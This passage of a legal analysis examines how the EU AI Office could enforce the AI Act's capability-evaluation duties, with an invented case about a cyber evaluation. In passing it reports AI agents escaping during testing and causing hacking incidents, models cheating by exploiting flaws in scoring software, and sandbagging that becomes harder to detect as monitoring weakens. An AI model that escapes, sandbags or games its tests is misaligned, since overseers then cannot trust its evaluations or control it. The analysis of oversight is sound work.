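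The Commission doesn't have to go through these in order. For example, it can fine a provider without testing the model if the provider's own records prove a breach.

### How the AI Office might learn of a problem

Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The panel, an advisory body of 60 independent experts, must set out its facts and reasons. After informing the AI Board, the Commission may use its powers to look into the matter, but it doesn't have to.

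Poor elicitation alone would probably not justify an alert about a risk. If a provider reported that its model solved 20% of a set of hacking tasks and a panel member reached 70% with a public scaffold, the higher score could indicate a concrete risk. Knowing only that the provider had made one attempt per task would give the panel reason to distrust the result, but no particular risk to report. The other ground for an alert could help if a provider had used weak benchmark scores to argue that its model was not among the most advanced.

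The panel should be able to recognise such problems. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists capability evaluation among the members' fields, and one member, Matthias Samwald, chaired the working group responsible for the Code's elicitation rules.

Employees may know more than the panel; a tester, for example, would know if a manager had stopped work on a scaffold while scores were still rising, even if the Model Report didn't mention it. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office has launched a secure tool through which people working with providers can report possible violations. The AI Office also has a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model to file formal complaints under Article 89(2). A company whose product performs far better than the provider's tests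 predicted would have useful evidence for such a complaint.

### Requests for information

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office can therefore ask for details that Annex XI doesn't mention, such as the number of attempts, the test-time compute, and the scaffolds that testers tried and rejected. It can also ask Meta for these details, although Meta has no duty under the Code to send a Model Report.

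A request for information must include its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work.

### Evaluations by the Commission

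Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. It can do so when the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the panel.

The second ground matters if a provider fully documents a weak test. The AI Office might then have enough information to decide that the provider broke the rules but still not know what the model can do. It could test the model to investigate the risk.

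The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how such evaluations work. The Commission must adopt a decision specifying the access it wants and the deadline. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, access can include:

- an API or the provider's internal interface;
- the source code and the weights;
- the infrastructure on which the model runs;
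- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while using the model.

The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and more, so if employees can use a helpful-only version, the Commission has a strong case for getting it too. If it had the weights, it could fine-tune the model to imitate an attacker. It can also set minimum requirements for speed and processing capacity, which would stop a provider from allowing too few requests for repeated attempts or long tasks after granting access. More generally, providers must not impose restrictions that substantially hinder an appropriate evaluation.

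The regulation protects the secrecy of the tests, as the Code's rule for outside evaluators does. The Commission can require a provider to stop logging the Commission's access where this is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

#### Outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. It can select them through an open call, keep a standing list, hire them under public procurement rules, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

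When it assesses an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the provider concerned or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could be a problem, because much of the relevant experience comes from testing models for their developers. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission can weigh independence against skill. Providers can object, giving reasons, if they think an expert fails the legal criteria, but they have no veto.

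### Measures and restrictions

As adopted in 2024, Article 93 gives the Commission no clear power to make a provider repeat a poor evaluation, a gap that affects elicitation. It lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly concern documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but it doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the evaluation duty.

The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk, such as stricter limits on help with hacking, but only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and for this Article 93 requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably expect strong evidence before upholding a recall, and an unreliable test would rarely be enough without other signs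 of danger.

The gap is less serious in practice, because a provider that might be fined for breaching Article 55 has good reason to repeat the test. During a structured dialogue, the provider can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding. These commitments could include better testing, although Article 93 refers to mitigation and not to evaluation.

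In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to take interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs a preliminary finding of an infringement and a risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It could then, for example, stop a provider from offering a model on the EU market. The infringement could be a breach of Article 55, so this power may help where Article 93 doesn't.

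### Fines

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 billion | €3 billion | €3 billion |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €300 million | €9 million | €15 million |

The maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €300 million, it is 5%. But the Commission must keep fines proportionate and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. It must also consider any commitments the provider made under a code of practice.

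The Commission can fine a provider for poor elicitation only if it shows that the provider breached its duties intentionally or negligently. A provider would have a good defence if it had made a serious effort and missed a technique nobody had published, but not if it had refused its engineers' request for a better scaffold.

The Commission can also fine a provider for failing to comply with a request for information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. These cases may be easier to prove. If a provider told the AI Office that it had made ten attempts per task but its logs showed only one, the Commission could fine it for the false answer without deciding what counts as state-of-the-art elicitation.

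Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct was continuous, from when it ended. An investigation interrupts this period. The long period suits elicitation because a weakness in a test may become visible only when users find better ways to use the model. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if it relied on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

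### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which can't be right, because a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by 26 August, when *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on them. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by the Commission's Henna Virkkunen on the weekend of 29 August, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes.

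#### Recipients and subjects

More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, but the Commission did not publish a list. Mondaq distinguishes two sets of requests. One concerned model safety and security, independent external evaluations, and monitoring after release. The other concerned copyright and training data and went to companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

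Mondaq says the second set of requests alone went to more than 30 companies, but Borak and Boursorama give that figure for all the requests combined. The figure therefore doesn't establish that 30 companies had to explain their safety tests. Mätzler reports that only providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

The Commission has not published the questions, and no public account mentions one about elicitation. In October, Virkkunen said they covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. External evaluation is the subject closest to elicitation, since questions about it may cover the time and access that outside testers received. The additional questions about Article 55 may also have covered test methods. But the requests followed the summer's hacking incidents, and the public statements focused more on containing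 models than on measuring their abilities.

#### Legal form

Providers of general-purpose models have to answer the August requests, although the title "Simple request for information" could suggest otherwise. For some AI systems that the AI Office supervises, companies have to answer only if the Commission makes the request by formal decision. They don't have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine them if they answer falsely. Article 91 makes no such distinction for general-purpose models, so Mondaq calls the August requests legally binding. A request for information is not an accusation and doesn't open formal proceedings.

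### What followed, September to December 2026

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. The Commission hasn't published the replies, so outsiders can't tell whether they include useful information about elicitation.

OpenAI and Anthropic have received the most attention. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes officials as saying on 31 July that both companies had briefed the Commission about their incidents before disclosing them publicly. On 9 October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named both as recipients of requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office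 had found the documents they provided voluntarily insufficient. That finding alone doesn't meet the first ground for an evaluation under Article 92, because that ground concerns information obtained under Article 91.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission had since asked both companies for more details. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

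These follow-up questions relate more directly to elicitation. A provider that has revised its risk assessment may have to explain how it changed its tests. Monitoring also matters because sandbagging is harder to detect when testers can no longer rely on a model's written reasoning.

As of early December, the Commission had not announced any Article 92 evaluation, formal proceedings or fine against a provider of a general-purpose model. It may have taken undisclosed steps, since it can test a model before opening proceedings.

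#### Whether the Act reaches testing before release

Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can investigate the summer's incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He also said it was a stretch to treat an agent that escapes during development as having been put into service.

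A Commission official said the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example, and Euronews noted that the incident had also affected customers in the EU.

Scannell's argument is plausible for a model that never reaches the market, but much weaker for elicitation before a release. Under Recital 114, providers should evaluate a model before first placing it on the market, and that duty would make little sense if the AI Office could never examine the tests. Once the model is on the market, the provider has to show that it evaluated the model properly, mostly with evidence from before the release. The exemption may therefore protect a company whose unreleased model breaks out of a test, but it shouldn't extend to a provider that releases a badly tested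 model.

### Staff and technical capacity

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission had proposed adding 38 employees for the Office's new enforcement tasks, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

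Chloé Touzet, policy lead at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk, put the number of people working on enforcement at only about 35. This figure roughly matches the compliance team and probably leaves out the safety team, whose expertise the AI Office would need to judge an evaluation. Even the two teams together have only 72 people, and they have other work to do. Pour Demain, another non-profit organisation, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

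As well as enough staff, the AI Office would need the skills and computing power that the Code requires for providers' own tests. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and his work includes model testing. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was also building its own secure environments to test the most advanced models.

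The AI Office also planned a July workshop, announced in the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), on the qualifications and independence of the external evaluators that providers need under the Code. Clearer criteria could also help the Commission, which will probably look for its own experts in the same small group.

### Dialogue or early use of the powers

The Commission prefers to start with informal talks. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says the AI Office will continue and possibly intensify them, but may use its formal powers if dialogue isn't enough. Virkkunen has nevertheless said the Commission is ready to take all necessary steps.

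Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil society organisations, including SaferAI, urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the regime's credibility depended on imposing penalties in appropriate cases. Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models and to examine biological and loss-of-control risks without waiting for a major incident.

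Dialogue has advantages over a formal case for enforcing elicitation duties. An engineer at the AI Office can ask why a provider made only one attempt per task, and the provider may repeat the test within days. A formal case would take much longer, and a court could overturn a fine based on the phrase "state of the art" while the meaning of that phrase remains unsettled. The Act also provides for dialogue before the Commission requests information, access or measures.

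But when the AI Office talks informally with one company, other providers don't learn what the Office considers good enough. The Office also depends on what the company chooses to tell it. In November, The Future Society, Pour Demain, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others similarly warned in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results, and to follow up the requests for information with the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

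The letter's case for verification is stronger than its case for fines. If the AI Office tested a leading model itself and got a much higher score than the provider had reported, it would have evidence of what better elicitation can achieve. It could then let the provider explain the difference before deciding on a penalty. A similar score would make the provider's result more credible, as long as the AI Office had used good methods.

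Political pressure could also affect how soon the Commission uses its stronger powers. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law on digital competition, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Most of the leading model providers are American, so a large fine under the AI Act would probably provoke a similar reaction. An evaluation would be less confrontational, but the Commission would still need to get access to a valuable model and have staff who know how to test it.

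## How the AI Office could judge whether elicitation was adequate

By early December 2026, the AI Office had not published a test for whether a provider's elicitation was adequate. Any account of how it would decide is therefore an interpretation of the Act and the Code. The best official example of how to interpret the Code concerns a different commitment.

### The Commission's report on Commitment 8

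The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) discusses how to interpret Commitment 8 of the safety chapter, which concerns who inside a company manages systemic risk. Providers must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

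The report uses the usual methods of EU legal interpretation, starting with the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose. It also considers general principles of EU law, especially proportionality and *effet utile*, which requires reading rules so that they have practical effect. It compares the three measures with best practices in other safety-critical industries and ends with recommendations, including a detailed checklist for allocating responsibilities.

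The catalogue lists the Commission's Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, which includes the AI Office, as the report's author. This gives the report some weight, but Commission departments also publish outside studies under their own names, and this report answers a research question and makes recommendations. It is not a Commission decision, and only the EU courts can give a binding interpretation of the Act. There appears to be no companion report on Measure 3.2 or Appendix 3.

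The AI Office has been more specific about who should test models than about how well they should test them. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The AI Office presented the system to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published its current views in October, noting that they may change. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office also told the Code's signatories in July that they may rely on clauses about marginal risk (the risk a model adds to what already exists) only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. It could give signatories similar guidance on Appendix 3.2.

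### The same method applied to Appendix 3.2

The wording of Appendix 3.2 mostly suggests comparing the provider with others. To judge whether a provider reached the "state of the art" or managed to "match" misuse actors, the AI Office has to look at what researchers and those actors can do. The word "minimise" is more about effort, because a provider can minimise a risk and the bad outcome can still happen.

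The surrounding text counts against judging a provider by results alone. The Code requires a safety margin for under-elicitation, which would be unnecessary if every compliant test revealed a model's full ability. It also requires a new risk assessment when evaluation methods improve materially. The drafters evidently expected better methods to appear after a release, but they did not make the earlier test a breach.

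The rule's purpose counts against judging a provider by its paperwork alone. The safety chapter calls for purposive interpretation to keep it "effective, relevant, and future-proof" (quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*). A well-documented procedure that uses outdated tools doesn't serve that purpose. *Effet utile* supports the same conclusion, because if any well-documented test were enough, the elicitation standard would add almost nothing to the documentation duties.

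These arguments allow three tests of adequacy, based on the provider's process, how its work compares with the state of the art, and what later testers elicited from the model.

### Judging the process

Under a process test, the AI Office would check whether the testers took sound steps for reasons they recorded at the time. It might check whether they tried several scaffolds, looked for crashes and refusals among the failed runs, and continued until the score levelled off.

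This is the fairest test for providers because they know before release what they have to do, and later events don't change whether their elicitation was adequate. It also suits fines, which require intention or negligence. A manager's refusal, without good reason, to give testers more computing time is evidence of negligence, but a low score isn't. The AI Office can apply the test without running the model, which matters because it has few staff. Commitment 8 helps too, because a provider that has allocated responsibilities clearly can tell the AI Office who decided to stop testing and what resources the testers had.

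The main weakness of a process test is that a provider can keep perfect records of a bad evaluation. Suppose a team had tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness at all six levels of reasoning effort. Its records would have shown a systematic search, but the team would have varied the wrong setting and missed the much higher score that Astra reached when the harness preserved its reasoning. The AI Office can only catch this with a process test if it also asks whether the steps were the right ones, which requires looking at what others were doing.

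### Comparing the provider with the forefront

The test that most closely follows the wording of Appendix 3.2 is a comparison. The AI Office would compare the provider's elicitation with the forefront of research and with what the misuse actors in the provider's scenarios could achieve. It is well placed to do this because it receives a Model Report from every signatory with a systemic-risk model. If one company gives its model 50 attempts at each hacking task and another gives it one, the AI Office can see the difference before either company can.

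*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, argues that evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare across providers because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. One company might count a single correct laboratory step as a success, while another requires the whole procedure. If their models score 60% and 40%, the gap may have nothing to do with elicitation. GovAI also observes that evaluations have largely focused on standard releases and have less consistently covered arrangements such as trusted access programmes, which give selected users special access. A provider that runs such a programme should include it when matching its tests to expected use.

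Methods at the forefront may also be secret. If a competitor discloses a better fine-tuning method only in its Model Report, the AI Office knows about it but the provider being assessed doesn't. The AI Office can't fairly blame the provider for not using the method, and it can't pass on a competitor's trade secret. It could publish a general description once several companies use the method, but by then it may no longer be at the forefront.

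The biggest problem, which Eder and colleagues identified, is that the Code has no rule for settling competing claims about the state of the art. The AI Office is still gathering views on some of these claims. In November 2026 the European Commission invited experts to a workshop, planned for January 2027, on the state of the art in "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Its questions include how much access the evaluators need and for how long. The AI Office could hardly penalise a provider for not using embedded evaluators while still asking experts how to use them.

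The comparison is much easier for established techniques, such as giving the model tools, allowing repeated attempts and testing helpful-only versions. In late 2026, it would be hard to dispute that these belong in a test of dangerous capabilities.

### Looking at what later testers achieved

Under an outcome test, the AI Office would ask whether a later tester got much better performance from the same model. The strongest argument for this test is that if an independent team far exceeds the provider's score, the provider missed something, even if its records look good. The AI Office can also apply the test itself by evaluating the model, and it doesn't first have to decide what counts as the state of the art.

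A later score that is higher than the provider's counts against the provider only if the provider tested badly. The score may also be higher because somebody has since invented a better method, or because the later tester spent more than any realistic attacker could.

The AI Office could exclude the other explanations by repeating the test with methods that were public before the release, on a budget that the misuse actors could afford. Some hindsight would remain, because the later tester already knows which method works best. Suppose researchers had published 20 scaffolds by the release date, only one of them works unusually well with this model, and the provider had time to try five. If the provider had no way to tell which one was best, it had a 25% chance of trying it.

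Luck can also produce a gap. Suppose the model's true success rate is 40%, and 30 teams each test it on 100 tasks of their own. On average, the best of the 30 results would be about 50%. If the AI Office hears only about the highest score, a gap of ten percentage points may be due entirely to chance.

The absence of a higher reported score does not show that elicitation was adequate, either. The provider may have tested the model well, or nobody else may have tried hard. For these reasons, a later result is better treated as a reason to open an investigation than as a final judgment on whether elicitation was adequate. The comparison is the legal standard because it follows the text, and the provider's records help show whether the provider could have met that standard at the time.

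### How much elicitation the AI Office can demand

Any of these tests could become unreasonable if the AI Office always demanded more, but proportionality limits what it can demand. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026), a policy article in *Science*, examines what that limit means for model evaluations. The article grew out of workshops that the AI Office organised, and nine of its 22 authors worked at the Office. They wrote in a personal capacity, so it isn't official policy, but it is a good indication of how some of the AI Office's staff approach the question.

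They argue that regulators lack a clear, scientifically grounded method for deciding when they may require an evaluation. Without one, regulators risk demanding too little to protect the public or too much of the providers. The article applies the three parts of the proportionality principle in turn:

- **Suitability:** The evaluation must provide a minimum amount of useful information about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous.
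- **Necessity:** No other evaluation may be at least as effective and less burdensome. The burden includes the cost of developing and running the test, and how far it intrudes on the provider's business.
- **Balancing:** The burden must not clearly outweigh the value of the information. This depends on how risky the model seems, how certain that estimate is, and what the provider can afford.

The article's main diagram shows each evaluation method as a curve relating burden to effectiveness. A tester moves along the curve by changing features such as the scaffold or the number of tasks. Choosing how thoroughly to elicit a model is therefore part of choosing an evaluation, and the AI Office would have to justify demanding better elicitation in the same way as demanding a different benchmark.

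#### The cyber example

Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with three existing tests in which a model finds and exploits flaws in open-source software:

| Test | What it offers | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Shows the model the code segments that contain planted flaws, so failure is informative but success is only a weak sign of risk | Low |
| BountyBench | Resembles experts' working conditions more closely and covers more kinds of task | Higher, because testers must set up several systems |
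| CyberGym | Covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and gives the most reliable statistics | Apparently the highest |

HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym each provide a level of information that the other two can't provide with fewer resources, so none of them is redundant. A regulator might therefore require only HonestCyberEval at first, and require BountyBench or CyberGym if there were signs of higher risk. This fits the Code, which lets providers start with quick checks and requires more thorough tests depending on the results.

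The approach works only if failing the low-effort test is informative. HonestCyberEval makes the task easier than a real attack, so a model that fails it would probably fail there too. A poor scaffold makes the model weaker than it would be in an attacker's hands, so failure then shows much less. The article requires a model to fail "convincingly and unambiguously" before a provider can stop, but it mentions static prompts and multiple-choice questions as possible first steps. The AI Office should accept such a step only if refusals or missing tools can't explain the low score.

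#### Consequences for providers

The AI Office probably can't demand the most expensive elicitation for every model, but it can demand more when a result is unclear or close to a danger threshold. The Code's recital on proportionality takes a similar approach. Mougan and colleagues also argue that the precautionary principle, which like proportionality is a principle of EU law, weighs considerably in favor of continuing elicitation until the testers are confident enough in their estimate.

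A provider's resources matter, and so does how far it created its own constraints. A small developer could fairly object to a test that would use up its yearly computing budget. A large company that gave its testers only ten days because it had already announced a launch date would have a much weaker case.

The article doesn't say how much information is enough or when two evaluations are equally effective. It treats both as open research problems that also require value judgements. EU courts give the Commission some discretion in such complex technical assessments, and the article cites the 1991 judgment *TU München* as an example. But that judgment also requires the Commission to examine the relevant facts carefully and impartially. Article 101 of the AI Act gives the Court of Justice unlimited jurisdiction to review fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. The AI Office therefore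 has more freedom to ask for a better test than to fine a provider for not having one.

### Why one score cannot settle the matter

Mougan and colleagues warn that no single metric can be used to compare how informative evaluations are. Even one metric can vary widely depending on how it is scored. For example, METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

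The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. A model cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring software. Testers can count such a run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. None of these choices is clearly right, because the run shows that the model found a shortcut but not whether it could have done the task as intended.

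If a provider regarded a time horizon of 40 hours as dangerous, GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below that level at 11.3 hours or well above it at 71, depending on how cheating was scored. The scoring choice would also distort an outcome test. If the provider reported 11.3 hours and a later tester reported 71, the tester would seem to have elicited a time horizon six times as long, when the two may have differed only in how they scored cheating.

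The AI Office should therefore score both sets of runs by the same rule before comparing them. Where the difference matters, it should have somebody remove the shortcut and rerun the affected tasks. It should also treat frequent cheating as evidence about the model's tendencies, since a model that ignores the limits of a task may be harder to control.

### An invented case

Suppose a signatory is about to release a model through an API. In its risk scenario, a criminal group with €10,000 tries to break into 200 companies. The signatory has a set of 200 hacking tasks and considers the model dangerous if it solves 60% of them. It underestimated its last model by 15 percentage points, so it sets a 15-point safety margin and will accept a measured score of up to 45%. The model scores 36%, and the signatory releases it.

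Some months later, an outside evaluator with access to the helpful-only version reports a much higher score. The AI Office collects the following evidence:

| Evidence | What the AI Office finds |
|---|---|
| Model Report | The model solved 36% of the tasks in up to five attempts each, using a helpful-only version, the provider's own scaffold and up to 500,000 tokens (pieces of text) per attempt |
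| Random samples | Two of the five runs stopped at the token limit. The AI Office asked for 100 more, and 30 of those had stopped there too |
| Compute records | The score was 21% with a limit of 125,000 tokens, 29% with 250,000 and 36% with 500,000. A manager cancelled a run with one million, which would have cost €8,000, to keep the launch date |
| Outside evaluator | The model solved 58% with one million tokens and a scaffold that researchers had published six weeks before the release. It solved 71% with a scaffold that they published three months after it |

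On its own, the Model Report suggests that the model is below the provider's limit of 45%. With 200 tasks, the 95% confidence interval around 36% runs from about 29% to 43%.

The samples and compute records show that many runs ended because the model ran out of tokens, not because it stopped attempting the task, and that each doubling of the token limit had added seven or eight percentage points to the score. Another seven points would have brought the score to 43%, and random error alone could then have taken it over 45%. The cancelled run could therefore have changed the decision to release the model.

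The evaluator's score of 58% also needs checking. Suppose the logs show that in 12 of the 116 solved tasks, the model read the answer from a file that the evaluator had left accessible by mistake. The score falls to 52% if the AI Office counts these tasks as failures, and to 55% if it excludes them. All three scores are above the provider's limit but below the 60% that the provider considers dangerous. The choice of scoring rule therefore does not affect the conclusion here, but the AI Office would need to calculate the score under each rule to know this.

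The provider had therefore underestimated the model by 16 to 22 percentage points, slightly more than its margin allowed for. It might reply that a better test would have justified a smaller margin, such as five points, which would have let it accept a score of 52%. That argument is reasonable in principle, but the provider would have had to change its Framework and explain the change before relying on the smaller margin.

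#### The verdict under each test

The provider fails the process test because a manager stopped the testing while the score was still rising and close to the limit. The provider chose the launch date itself, and €8,000 is trivial for a company that trains models of this size. Stopping would have been sound if the records had shown that doubling the token limit no longer raised the score.

It probably also fails the comparison test. The provider could argue that six weeks was too short to try a new scaffold and that nobody had confirmed its results. This would be a decent defence if the provider had tried the scaffold on a few tasks and found no benefit, but it never did. The duty to match the misuse actors is a stronger ground, because it doesn't depend on what counts as the forefront. The group could have downloaded the scaffold for free, and five attempts at each of 200 companies would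 have cost about €8,000, within its budget.

Under the outcome test, the result depends on which of the evaluator's scores the AI Office uses. The scores of 52% to 58% come from methods that were available before the release, so they count against the provider. The 71% score doesn't, because nobody could have used that scaffold then. But it puts the model above the danger threshold now, so the provider has to reassess the risk and update its Model Report.

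A small change to the facts shows why these scores need separate treatment. Suppose the provider's score had levelled off at 36%, the public scaffold had added nothing, and only the later one had raised the score to 71%:

| Test | Original facts | Only the later scaffold helps |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Fails, because of the cancelled run | Passes |
| Comparison | Probably fails, because the misuse actors could have done better | Passes |
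| Outcome, with methods available before release | Fails, at 52% to 58% | Passes |
| Outcome, with any method | Fails, at 71% | Fails, at 71% |

In the changed case, where the scaffold is new, an outcome test that allowed any elicitation method would fault a provider that had done nothing wrong. The provider would still have to reassess the model, because its customers and any attackers can now use the scaffold too.

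On the original facts, the AI Office would have good grounds for finding that the evaluation fell short of the state of the art that Article 55 requires. The cancelled run would also support a finding of negligence. A fine might still be disproportionate, particularly if the provider repeated the test and added safeguards as soon as it learned of the evaluator's result.

### A provider that has not signed the Code

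If the same company had refused to sign the Code of Practice, it would not have to send the AI Office a Model Report or random samples, or set a safety margin.

The legal question would be whether the evaluation met Article 55 itself. Much the same is true for signatories, because the Commission can't fine them for breaching the Code alone. Signing the Code doesn't prove compliance either. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* points out that, by the Code's own terms, even following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

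According to GovAI, the Code still informs the Commission's assessment of the alternative methods that non-signatories use. Mätzler concludes from the August requests for information that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that a non-signatory could compare its measures with the Code's in a gap analysis. The company could therefore replace the techniques in Appendix 3.2 with others, such as fine-tuning in place of a better scaffold, but it would need to show that they reveal about as much.

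Whether a provider has signed the Code would affect the AI Office's evidence more than the standard it applies. Under the Code, signatories give outside evaluators free access to the least-restricted version of a released model, which is how the evaluator in the invented case obtained its scores. A non-signatory doesn't have to offer this access. Outside evaluators might then have only the ordinary product, whose refusals would lower the score, and the AI Office might never learn that the model could do better. The AI Office could evaluate the model itself, but it would first need a reason to do so.

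The AI Office could still request the company's test records, but some might not exist, because the Act doesn't expressly require a provider to record why it cancelled a run. Missing records would make a process test harder to apply. They would also hurt the company, which has to show that it used other adequate means to comply and will find that difficult if it can't explain why it stopped testing.

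The company would have somewhat better arguments under a comparison test. It is not bound by the Code's definition of "state of the art" as the forefront of the field, so it could claim that the term in Article 55 covers only methods that others have already tried and confirmed. A six-week-old scaffold might not qualify. The AI Office could reply that Article 55 omits the words "generally acknowledged", which the Act uses for high-risk systems. But the Office would have to derive the duty to match misuse actors' elicitation capabilities from the purpose of the evaluation and from recital 110.

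Without a safety margin, the company could also point out that none of the scores from methods available at the time reached 60%. That would help it argue that the release was safe, but not that the evaluation was adequate, because it had measured 36% and didn't know how much higher the true figure was. On these facts, a non-signatory would probably be in breach as well, though the AI Office would need more requests, more time and perhaps its own evaluation to prove it.
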